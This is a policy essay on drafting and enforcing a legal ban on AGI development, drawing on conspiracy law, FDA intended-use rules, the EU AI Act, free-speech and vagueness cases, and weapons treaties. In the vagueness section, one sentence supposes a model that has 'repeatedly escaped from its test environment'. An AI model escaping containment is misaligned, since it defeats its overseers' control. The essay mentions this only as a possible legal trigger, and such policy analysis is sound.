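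Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime. The general US federal statute also requires that one of them do something to advance the plan, but that act can be as innocent as renting an office. TsviBT imagined a company called "Let's Build A Nuclear Bomb, Inc." that hires scientists and engineers to blow up a city. He assumed that the authorities would shut it down long before it tried to smuggle uranium, even if its staff had only worked on theory at a whiteboard. An AGI conspiracy charge could come just as early. The founders' emails and their pitch to investors would show the agreement, and one founder might testify against the others in exchange for a lighter sentence.

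A company's suppliers can also face a conspiracy charge, though knowing how their goods will be used is usually not enough to convict them. In 1940 the US Supreme Court cleared suppliers who had sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers, even though some knew what the goods were for. Three years later it upheld the conviction of a wholesaler that kept mailing a small-town doctor far more morphine than his patients could need. A chip maker that fills an ordinary order from an AGI developer seems closer to the position of the sugar sellers. One chip maker, Nvidia, has reportedly invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, according to Singh. If it made an investment like that after a ban took effect, it would be more exposed to a conspiracy charge, because an investor gains if the project succeeds.

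Companies' past public statements would not be enough by themselves to convict anyone. The US Constitution forbids punishing people for something that was legal when they did it, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company still had the aim after the law took effect. If a company announced that day that it had given up on AGI, but the same team kept following the same research plan, a jury could use the old statements to help decide whether to believe the announcement.

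### Dropping the word and keeping the work

Companies already change their vocabulary without a ban. OpenAI's charter mentions AGI 12 times, while Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, mentions it twice. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change in its headline as "Less AGI, more power question". In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, a group campaigning for an international prohibition on superintelligence, Leahy and Alfour complain that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have publicly stated that they are building superintelligence, while Anthropic uses "euphemisms" such as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A ban that relied on declared aims would be hardest on Safe Superintelligence and easiest on a company that described its aim with a metaphor, even if both were doing the same research.

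TsviBT's "generalist scientist tool-AI" is now a corporate plan. OpenAI expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. It describes such systems as help for its own researchers, who need them to test ideas and find mistakes. That description may be honest, and a jury might accept that the system is a laboratory instrument, but a system that can do any research a person can do would meet many definitions of AGI.

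AGI could also come from a project that never aimed at it. Suppose a company wants only to sell a better coding assistant, and each year's version turns out to be good at more kinds of office work. At some point it might match people across most mental work. Altman expects the technology's "emergent behaviors" to become harder to predict. A ban on aims would never apply to this company, but it could shut down a start-up that had declared the goal of building AGI and had no working system.

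A ban on aims would also discourage companies from disclosing their progress. OpenAI says it has decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. It hopes developers will use the measure to set shared limits on capability. Under a ban on aims, its lawyers would probably advise it to publish nothing that showed its progress towards superintelligence, so regulators would know less than they do now.

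### How drug law deals with relabelling

American drug regulators have had to deal with relabelling for decades, because a product's legal status can depend on its purpose. Under the federal statute, a product is a drug if someone intends it to treat or prevent disease or, unless it is a food, to affect the structure or function of the body. In 2009 the FDA warned General Mills that it was selling Cheerios as an unapproved drug. The cereal had not changed, but General Mills had claimed on the box that it could lower cholesterol by 4 per cent in six weeks, and that claim alone brought it under the rules for drugs.

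If claims can turn a product into a drug, sellers have a reason to drop the claims. Some websites sell semaglutide, the active ingredient in the weight-loss drug Wegovy, in vials labelled "for research use only". The FDA doesn't have to accept the label. Under its regulation on intended use, 21 CFR 201.128, officials can infer sellers' "objective intent" from what they say, from a product's design or composition, and from the circumstances in which they distribute it. In late 2024 the agency sent warning letters to several of these sellers, arguing that their own websites showed they meant customers to inject the product.

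The FDA amended the regulation in 2021, adding the words about design and composition. The amendment also made clear that a company does not intend an unapproved use of an approved drug merely because it knows that doctors prescribe it that way. An AGI law could borrow both parts. An investigator could consider a model's design as well as the company's description of it, but the company would not be guilty merely because it knew that customers were using its coding assistant for AI research.

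| Kind of evidence | Vials labelled "for research use only" | A model described as an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | Advice on doses, or customers' weight-loss stories, on the seller's website | Pitches to investors, job interviews, internal messages |
| Design or composition | The vial contains semaglutide | Developers train one model on tasks from every profession |
| Circumstances | The seller also offers syringes and has few customers with laboratories | The company keeps its best version to do its own AI research |

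The comparison is weakest on design. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory has an innocent reason to buy semaglutide for research, so the contents of the vial are good evidence of the seller's purpose. A large general-purpose training run could be meant to produce either an office assistant or AGI. An investigator would look at how much computing power the company used and how many kinds of work the model could do, which are the measurements a purpose-based ban was supposed to make unnecessary. They would still be useful, and a company could not escape the ban by staying just under a threshold, because a court would weigh the measurements along with the other evidence.

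The FDA's attempt to regulate cigarettes shows how long such a case can take. Tobacco companies made no medical claims for cigarettes, but in 1996 the agency claimed authority over them. It used the companies' internal documents to argue that the companies designed cigarettes to deliver nicotine and so intended to affect the body. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco, without deciding whether the documents proved intent. Congress gave the agency that power in 2009, in a law that covers tobacco products by name. Cigarettes stayed on sale throughout the 13-year dispute.

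### Purpose and effect in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Many of the Act's strictest duties depend on this purpose. For example, a system intended for sorting job applications is high-risk, while a general chatbot whose provider excludes that use may not be. If an employer then uses the chatbot to sort applications anyway, the Act can treat the employer as the provider and give it the provider's duties. This works because someone has to use the system for the regulated purpose. If the danger comes from building AGI at all, there may be no later user to hold responsible.

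Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices, uses different wording for manipulation. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A provider can therefore break this rule without meaning to manipulate anyone.

An AGI ban with the same wording would prohibit developing AI with the objective, or the effect, of matching people across most mental work. The word "effect" would cover a coding assistant that became AGI by accident, and a company would gain nothing by hiding its aims. But to rely on effect, a prosecutor would have to prove that the system was AGI, which would be possible only once it existed. A case based on the objective could be brought earlier, though the prosecutor would again have to prove what the company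 wanted. Using both words would cover more projects than using either alone, but both depend on the meaning of AGI, which is uncertain.

### Free speech and the encryption cases

In the United States, a defendant could also argue that a ban on aims punishes speech. That argument is weak when prosecutors use a company's statements as evidence, because the Supreme Court held in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment allows them to use a defendant's words to prove intent. Job advertisements get little protection if the job is illegal. In a 1973 case about newspaper columns that listed jobs by sex, the court remarked that the government could certainly forbid a newspaper to print an ad for narcotics.

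Punishing the statements themselves would be much riskier. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of a drug company salesman who had promoted a medicine for unapproved uses. Doctors could lawfully prescribe it for those uses, and the court concluded that prosecutors had punished him for what he said. A law that let companies build superintelligence but forbade them to name it as a goal would be vulnerable to the same challenge. TsviBT's proposed offence of paying people to make AGI therefore needs to be backed by a valid ban on making AGI.

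A harder objection is that computer code can be speech. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a licence, since people abroad could download the code if he posted it online. He sued in 1995. A district court ruled in his favour, and in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) an appeals panel upheld the ruling by two votes to one. It held that source code can express ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion over who could publish, without adequate review by the courts.

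The rules had also been easy to get round. Officials allowed a textbook on cryptography out of the country but refused a licence for a disk containing the same code. Supporters of PGP, an encryption program, printed its source code as books, shipped them to Europe and scanned the pages back into a computer.

Bernstein's victory is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in 2000 before the rehearing. Another appeals court ruled that year that source code is protected speech. But in 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

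The choice of verb in an AGI ban matters a great deal. TsviBT's first offence is to "write" an AGI, which invites the comparison with Bernstein and could threaten a researcher who publishes an algorithm. A ban on training or running an AGI would be easier to defend because it would regulate the operation of a machine. It would also leave people free to publish the ideas that make AGI possible. If officials could grant exceptions, the law would need clear criteria and quick access to a court. The panel disliked the encryption rules in large part because they lacked both.

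### How much secrecy would slow the work

TsviBT expected even a ban that companies could evade to slow research. Companies could no longer recruit, raise money or publish openly, though how much that would hurt depends on the company.

A ban on aims would probably hurt Safe Superintelligence most. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, and it plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. Singh cites a count by The Economist, which found that 29 new AI research companies had raised $23 billion in two years and that fewer than 35 per cent of them had released a commercial product. Investors in such companies are largely paying for an aim. Founders who could not state that aim would have to describe a different business and explain to investors why they weren't pursuing that business.

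Meta can pay for research from its existing business, and more than 10 million people have activated Muse, its personal AI agent, according to Infobae. In *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Zuckerberg recalls deciding to commit $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the models. Meta could continue much of this work under a ban by describing it as building a better assistant. But as a listed company, it would risk a securities fraud case if it misled shareholders about the purpose of such spending, a problem that a private start-up might avoid. To hide that purpose, its managers would also have to mislead many of their staff or trust all of them to keep the secret.

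Publication matters less to the large companies than TsviBT assumed. OpenAI had already written in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce what it published. University researchers depend on publication much more, and a ban might persuade many of them to work on something else. That could slow the whole field, since better algorithms have made training far cheaper. Leahy and Alfour cite former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who reports that the early language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.

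The delay might not last. Those figures amount to an almost 600-fold fall in cost since GPT-2 appeared in 2019. If the cost of today's largest models fell as fast, a training run that now costs $1 billion would cost about $1.7 million in roughly seven years. A ban on aims would slow the search for better algorithms, so the fall might take longer. But a group that needed only $1.7 million could do without public investors, job advertisements and a mission statement, so investigators would have far fewer documents to prove what it was trying to build.

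## Obscenity law: what became of "I know it when I see it"

When a group leaves few documents about its aims, a court has to judge the project mainly by what it has built. Distributing obscene material is a crime in most states, so American courts have decades of experience judging obscenity, which they have struggled to define. Justice Potter Stewart said of pornography, "I know it when I see it", but he gave up on that approach nine years later, so his remark offers limited encouragement to someone who wants to ban AGI without a technical definition.

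### The film that Stewart cleared

In November 1959 Nico Jacobellis, who managed an art cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, showed the French film *Les Amants*. The film is about a woman who leaves her husband and family for a young archaeologist, and it has one explicit love scene, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. After a complaint, police raided the cinema, confiscated the film and arrested Jacobellis, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*. An Ohio court fined him $2,500, but the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction in June 1964.

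The six justices who voted for Jacobellis could not agree on a reason. Stewart thought the Constitution let governments punish only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define it, writing that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so", but said that he knew it when he saw it and that this film "is not that". The passage is reprinted in *Regulation of Obscenity*, a teaching page from the University of Missouri-Kansas City.

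Stewart used the phrase to clear a defendant, which people who quote it usually leave out. A judge can be sure that something is far from a line without knowing exactly where the line is. In the same way, a court could dismiss a charge against the makers of translation software without defining AGI. Sending someone to prison without knowing where the line is would be much harder to justify, and Stewart's test didn't help a cinema manager who had to choose films before any judge had seen them. Stewart later complained that the phrase might end up as his epitaph, according to the *Jacobellis v. Ohio* entry in Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia of free speech.

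### Nine justices with six tests

The U.S. Supreme Court had started with a definition of obscenity. In *Roth v. United States* (1957), five justices agreed to ask whether the average person, applying community standards, would find that a work's main theme appealed to "prurient interest". A Georgia statute later defined this as "a shameful or morbid interest in nudity, sex or excretion". The agreement had broken down by 1967, as Justice William Brennan, who wrote the *Roth* opinion, described in his dissent in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973).

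| Justices | What they thought a government could ban as obscene |
|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | Nothing |
| Stewart | Hard-core pornography |
| Harlan | Hard-core pornography if the government was federal; a state could also ban what its courts reasonably found fundamentally offensive |
| Warren, Brennan, Fortas | Works that appealed to prurient interest, were patently offensive and were "utterly without redeeming social value" |
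| Clark | Works that appealed to prurient interest and were patently offensive, with social value counting only as part of that judgment |
| White | Works whose main theme appealed to prurient interest and went beyond customary limits of candour |

Even justices who shared a test could apply it differently. Brennan thought "community standards" meant national standards, while Chief Justice Earl Warren thought it meant local ones. After three obscenity cases in 1966 produced 14 separate opinions, Justice Hugo Black wrote that not even the most learned judge could know in advance whether the Court would find something obscene.

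In 1967 the Court stopped trying to agree on a test for obscenity. In *Redrup v. New York*, a short unsigned opinion, it reversed the conviction of a newsstand clerk who had sold two paperbacks to a plainclothes policeman, along with the judgments in two other cases. From then on, whenever at least five justices decided, each by his own test, that the material in a case was not obscene, the Court simply reversed. Justice Brennan counted 31 cases that ended this way, including the three in *Redrup*. Eleven of them take up only 15 pages of the Court's official reports. The whole ruling in *Cain v. Kentucky* (1970) is a sentence reversing the judgment and a citation of *Redrup*.

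A lawyer could sometimes predict the result by counting votes, because Black and Douglas voted against every obscenity conviction. While both were on the Court, a defendant needed only three more votes. But a bookseller who read *Cain* would have learned nothing about which other films or books were legal.

Most of the justices had to look at the material to decide these cases. The UMKC page quotes Bob Woodward and Scott Armstrong's book *The Brethren*, which describes "movie day", when justices and their clerks watched the films in a basement storeroom or a conference room. Clerks would call out in the dark, "I know it when I see it." Justice John Harlan's sight was so poor in his later years that somebody had to describe the action to him.

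A vague standard usually becomes clearer as courts apply it, because each decision gives reasons that later courts can follow, but the *Redrup* decisions gave none. Judges in AGI cases might also say little, since a full explanation could reveal trade secrets or tell other groups how to build something dangerous. They would need to publish at least enough for the next developer to know what the law prohibits.

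### *Miller* and Brennan's dissent

In 1973 five justices finally agreed on a test, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973). Marvin Miller had advertised illustrated sex books by mass mailing, and one envelope reached a restaurant in Newport Beach. The manager and his mother opened it, found five explicit brochures and complained to the police. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that a work is obscene only if it meets all three of these conditions:

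- The average person, applying community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest.
- It shows or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines.
- As a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

The second condition is partly a rule, because the state has to specify beforehand which sexual conduct it means. The other two are standards. An AGI law could have the same structure, with a list of capabilities and a general judgment that applies only to systems with at least one of them. The list would help limit which systems the law covers, as a definition would, without having to describe general intelligence completely.

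Burger thought the test gave dealers fair notice. He wrote that governments could not regulate hard-core pornography at all if they first needed "ultimate, god-like precision". He trusted juries to apply the test, as he trusted them to decide cases of rape and murder. TsviBT made the same comparison with murder half a century later.

Brennan explained his disagreement in *Paris*, which the Court decided the same day. After 16 years of trying, he had concluded that nobody could define obscenity clearly enough to justify banning it outright. Dealers could not tell what was legal, so some would stop selling lawful books to be safe. The Supreme Court also had to keep reviewing individual works, because in practice "almost every case is 'marginal'". Stewart joined the opinion, which quotes his phrase as an example of the problem.

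Brennan considered the alternatives. The Court could let states ban any picture or description of human sexual organs. That rule would be clear, but he called it "appallingly overbroad" because it would also cover a great deal of art, literature and science. The Court could leave the decision to juries and rarely interfere, which would save the justices work but make the law even less predictable. It could adopt Black and Douglas's view that governments may not ban obscenity at all, but he thought that took too much power from the states. Brennan preferred to let states keep such material from children and unwilling adults without banning it for everyone else.

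Burger pointed out that this would not remove the need for a definition, because a state that kept obscene material from children would still have to decide which material was obscene. But a mistake would do less damage, because an adult could still buy a book that a court had wrongly kept from children. Similarly, a legislature could use a vague definition of AGI to decide which projects need extra inspections, but require a clearer one before it closed a laboratory or imprisoned anyone.

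A legislature drafting an AGI ban may also be able to choose the kind of clear, overbroad law that Brennan rejected for obscenity because the Constitution protects most writing about sex. Courts generally let a government regulate business more broadly than necessary if the government has a rational reason, so a ban on all training runs above a certain size could probably survive a court challenge even if most of those runs were harmless. Developers could still argue that code is speech, as plaintiffs did in the encryption cases.

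### A jury gets it wrong

The new test soon ran into trouble over *Carnal Knowledge*, a film about the sex lives of two college friends, played by Jack Nicholson and Art Garfunkel. Police in Albany, Georgia, had seized the film in January 1972. Many critics had put it among the ten best films of 1971, and it had already played in 29 Georgia towns. A local jury watched it and convicted the cinema's manager, Billy Jenkins, who got a $750 fine and a year's probation. The Georgia Supreme Court upheld the verdict a few days after *Miller*.

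Georgia argued that *Miller* left obscenity for the jury to decide, and that the jury had decided. In *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court justices watched the film and unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the camera did not show the actors' bodies during the sex scenes, and that nudity alone did not make a film obscene. He explained that juries did not have "unbridled discretion" and could not, for example, convict someone over a picture of a woman with a bare midriff, even if all the jurors agreed.

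Brennan also voted to reverse, but said the case proved his point, since the Court was still deciding what was obscene one film at a time. He was right that *Miller* had not ended this. Still, *Jenkins* improved on the *Redrup* decisions because it gave reasons. A cinema manager could learn from it that ordinary nudity in a serious film was legal.

*Miller* and *Paris* are still the leading precedents, according to Teaching American History's *Miller v. California*, but the law has not had much effect on pornography. The UMKC page reports that prosecutors came to concentrate on material involving children or violence, and that cable television and the internet made it practically impossible to regulate the rest. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban sexual images of children without meeting the *Miller* test. Prosecutors in those cases now mainly have to prove the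 child's age and what the image shows, instead of relying on a jury's idea of what is offensive. Tegmark's comparison with this area of law is therefore weaker than it looks, because lawmakers could choose an age, and AGI has no agreed equivalent.

### How vague can a criminal law be?

Brennan relied on the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which applies to criminal laws of all kinds. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that a law must give people fair notice and set standards that stop police, judges and juries from enforcing it however they like. Richard Grayned had joined a demonstration outside an Illinois high school, and the city prosecuted him for making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" classes. The Court upheld the ordinance, saying that "we can never expect mathematical certainty from our language". The words were broad, but a court could compare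 the noise with what was normal for that school at that hour. An AGI law would be easier to defend if it also gave courts a comparison to make, such as between the system and the people who normally do certain named tasks.

In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) the Court was more concerned about enforcement. San Diego police had detained or arrested Edward Lawson, who liked to walk around the city, about 15 times in less than two years. A California law required people loitering or wandering to show "credible and reliable" identification if an officer asked. The Court struck the law down because it let officers decide for themselves what was credible. TsviBT's idea of charging AGI researchers with loosely related crimes would raise the same worry. An AGI statute would need to specify what entitles the FBI to open an investigation.

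The Court allows some laws to be vaguer than others. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), an Illinois village required shops to get a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". A record shop that sold pipes and roach clips complained that it could not tell which items the village meant. The Court upheld the ordinance. It tolerates more vagueness in business regulations, because companies can be expected to read the law before they act and can ask officials what it means. It also tolerates more when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. It is strictest with laws that might discourage people from using constitutional rights such as free speech.

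An AGI law would fall somewhere between these categories. Its main targets would be companies with large legal departments, which would help the government defend it. Prison sentences or any ban on publishing research would invite stricter review. A legislature could put the vaguer parts of the law in a licensing scheme backed by fines, and reserve imprisonment for people who knowingly defied an order.

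A requirement to prove the defendant's state of mind can also help a vague law survive. The Court said so in *Hoffman Estates* and relied on the idea again in *Posters 'N' Things v. United States* (1994). The owner of an Iowa business was convicted under a federal law against selling drug paraphernalia by post. The Court read the law to require proof that she knew customers were likely to use the goods with drugs, and rejected her argument that the law was too vague. The statute also listed examples of paraphernalia and the evidence that courts should consider.

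The effect of an AGI ban would depend heavily on what the defendant has to know. In an obscenity case decided on the same day as *Jenkins*, the Court said prosecutors must show that a dealer knew the content and character of the material, but not that he knew it was legally obscene. An engineer might understand everything about her model and sincerely believe that it is not AGI. Under the obscenity approach, a jury could still convict her, and she would have had to guess how the jury would define the term. If prosecutors had to prove that she believed the model was AGI, she would be acquitted, as would anyone else whose private definition was narrow enough.

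The Court can also strike down a law after trying for years to interpret it. The Armed Career Criminal Act sets a minimum sentence of 15 years for people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. One clause counted any crime involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another" as a violent felony. The Court tried to settle what those words meant in four cases between 2007 and 2011, involving crimes such as attempted burglary, drunk driving and fleeing the police by car. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), it gave up and declared the clause unconstitutional.

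Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion blamed the way courts had to apply the clause. They had to imagine a typical example of the crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether the danger was serious enough, without considering what the defendant had done. Scalia said the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws under which juries decide whether real conduct created a "substantial risk". A ban on building AI that "could cause human extinction" might have the fault he described, since a jury would have to imagine what an unfinished system might later do and how likely that was. A ban on training a model after it had repeatedly escaped from its test environment would at least depend on something that had already happened.

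*Johnson* also weakened one defence of vague laws. The government argued that some crimes were clearly dangerous enough to fall under the clause, and Scalia replied that a few easy cases do not save a vague law. Prosecutors therefore might not be able to defend an AGI ban just by pointing to a company that openly says it is building superintelligence. Defendants have also challenged drug-analogue laws, which ban substances similar to listed drugs, as too vague.

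### What would be different about AGI

Courts in obscenity cases judged thousands of finished works, and appeals judges could check a jury's verdict by watching the film themselves, as they did in *Jenkins*. There would be few AGI cases, and so few precedents, and many would concern unfinished systems. An appeals court could read the research plan and the test results, but it could not tell from examining a half-trained model what the model would become.

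Judges would also need more help from experts in an AGI case. In *Paris*, the Court said Georgia did not need expert witnesses, because the films were the best evidence of what they showed. Jurors know something about their community's attitudes to sex from living there, but they have no similar experience of deciding whether a program can learn any kind of mental work. Each side would therefore hire experts, and experts themselves disagree about what AGI means.

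Mistakes may also be harder to correct in AGI cases. Jacobellis had to wait more than four years to clear his name, but once he won, cinemas could show *Les Amants* again. An AI company might not survive a four-year wait. If a court wrongly let a dangerous project continue, a later ruling might come too late to prevent the harm. Refining a standard slowly through appeals is therefore much less attractive for AGI than it was for films.

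Having few projects also makes it practical for developers to ask for a decision before they start. Georgia had done something similar in *Paris*. It brought a civil case to find out whether the two cinemas' films were obscene, instead of prosecuting the cinemas, and let them keep showing the films until the state's highest court ruled. Burger said this gave exhibitors "the best possible notice", and suggested that the procedure would be better still if they could bring such a case themselves. A company that starts a few very large training runs a year could manage this, though it would have been a burden for a bookseller with thousands of titles.

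American merger law already works much like this. The legal test, whether a merger may "substantially" lessen competition, is vague. But companies planning a merger above a certain size must usually tell the government and wait, typically 30 days, while officials decide whether to challenge it. An AI developer could submit its research plan in the same way, get a written answer and appeal to a court if it disagreed. The approval would cover only the submitted plan, so the developer would have to apply again if its tests showed abilities it had not predicted.

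A developer trying to hide an AGI project would not apply for approval. Prosecutors could then charge the developer with training a model without approval, and they would not have to prove that the model was AGI. They would need a clear rule about which projects had to apply, such as one based on computing power.

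## Weapons treaties and virus research: bans on purposes and limits in kilograms

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons without a precise test for what counts as one. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Whether a flask of anthrax spores is legal can therefore depend on whether the laboratory holding it tests vaccines or fills bombs. The treaty now has 189 member states, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

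Britain proposed much of this wording in 1969. A list of forbidden germs would have hindered medicine, because researchers need dangerous microbes to develop vaccines and treatments, as the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* explains. A list would also have become outdated. Scientists learned to move genes between organisms in the early 1970s, and the treaty covered the results without amendment.

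The test depends on more than what a government says it intends. A government with ten tonnes of anthrax spores cannot plausibly claim to be testing vaccines, because no vaccine programme needs that much. An AGI law could copy this by forbidding training runs of a type and size that permitted work does not justify. But a company could nearly always justify training a large general-purpose model, because it can sell much of what the model does, whereas tonnes of anthrax have no commercial use.

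Britain's draft would also have banned research aimed at producing the weapons. The final text covers development and later stages but not research, partly because the same experiments can serve both attack and defence. A ban on AGI research would have to start at the research stage, which the treaty omits.

### A ban without inspectors

The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then expanded its germ-weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products while secretly developing weapons from plague, anthrax and smallpox. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir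 Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and might expose commercial and defence secrets.

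The treaty failed to stop the Soviet programme because outsiders could not inspect its buildings. A more precise definition would not have helped. Any list of forbidden germs would have included anthrax, plague and smallpox, and officials who lied about vaccine factories could also have lied about working on the listed germs.

UN inspections in Iraq showed how useful the words "in quantities" can be. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors unusual powers to search the country. They found that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so it had bought nearly two centuries' supply. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin in bulk.

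In other cases, it is unclear whether a project violates the treaty even when the facts are known. According to the encyclopedia article, a test based on intent blurs the line between defensive and offensive work. In 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small plant capable of producing germs, and had planned to reproduce a genetically altered strain of anthrax. Officials called these projects defensive. Some arms control experts thought the bomblet violated the treaty, but no international body had the authority to decide.

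Domestic courts do have that authority. Under American law, people can go to prison for up to ten years for knowingly possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. In May 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, called emergency services when his wife died of heart failure. Police noticed the laboratory equipment and bacteria he used in his art, and the FBI investigated him for bioterrorism. The bacteria were harmless, and a grand jury indicted him for mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained bacteria worth $256, not for possessing a biological weapon. A judge dismissed the case in 2008, after Kurtz had spent almost four years fighting it. TsviBT thought this kind of loosely related charge might deter AGI researchers, but Kurtz had done nothing the weapons law was meant to prevent.

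### How the chemical treaty uses lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also defines weapons by purpose. It counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity consistent with that purpose. It also has three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and where inspectors routinely go. A chemical can count as a weapon without being listed. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because water companies and factories use huge amounts of it, but a chlorine bomb is still illegal.

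The schedules set numerical limits. The first schedule lists chemicals with few peaceful uses, such as sarin, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. The second includes thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. A plant that makes more than one tonne of it in a year must declare its production, and one that makes more than ten tonnes is subject to inspection. A factory owner can read these rules and know what to report. A person who stays below every limit still breaks the treaty if they intend to use the chemicals to poison people.

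Novichok nerve agents tested this arrangement. Soviet chemists secretly developed the agents from the 1970s, and the schedules did not list them when the treaty took effect. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who revealed the programme, warned that inspectors would find the agents' components hard to control because they had ordinary industrial uses. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok agent on the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The treaty's general definition already made that weapon illegal. In November 2019 the members agreed to add Novichok agents to the first schedule, and the change took effect in June 2020.

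Ten weeks later, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Inspectors from the treaty's organisation found a nerve agent in his samples that resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list. The members had spent more than a year updating the schedules, but the first prominent case afterwards still depended on the general definition.

A definition this broad can also cover too much. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had got her friend pregnant, and spread irritating chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob. The friend got a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the treaty in the United States, because she had used toxic chemicals for a purpose that was plainly not peaceful. In *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned her conviction.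 Most of the justices thought Congress would have said so more clearly if it had wanted to treat ordinary local assaults as chemical weapons cases. The other three thought the wording clearly covered her.

Governments can also disagree about the permitted purposes. The treaty allows chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a powerful anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. The treaty's members did not clarify the standard until 2021, when they formally decided by vote that using such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement.

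### Where the nuclear numbers come from

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernández argued that nuclear treaties work because they ban specific activities with "crisp, enforceable thresholds". She gave four figures as examples, but none of them is a limit written into a treaty.

| Hernández's example | Source of the figure | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A yardstick for inspections |
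| 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | IAEA | A yardstick that counts only the uranium-235 inside |
| Zero-yield tests | Governments' statements about the 1996 test-ban treaty | An interpretation of a treaty not yet in force |
| 500 kg carried 300 km | Missile Technology Control Regime | A voluntary guideline on exports |

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium as 8 kg, roughly the amount at which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It uses the figure to decide how often to inspect a plant and how much missing material it must be able to detect. A country may legally hold far more. Japan has more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, over 1,000 times that amount, and inspectors monitor it. A country also can't justify diverting 7 kg to a weapons programme on the grounds that it is less than 8 kg, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about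 6 kg.

The uranium figure refers to 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, in uranium enriched to at least 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent, a significant quantity would be 125 kg of uranium, and Hernández's 25 kg would contain only 5 kg of uranium-235.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids countries without nuclear weapons to manufacture or acquire them, but it includes neither figure and doesn't define "manufacture" or "nuclear weapon". When senators asked what "manufacture" meant, William Foster, who led the American arms control agency, answered that facts showing an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would tend to show a violation. Building a prototype bomb would count, but enriching uranium for a peaceful programme under inspection would not. The treaty's ban therefore depends on purpose, and the IAEA's kilogram figures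 help inspectors find evidence of that purpose.

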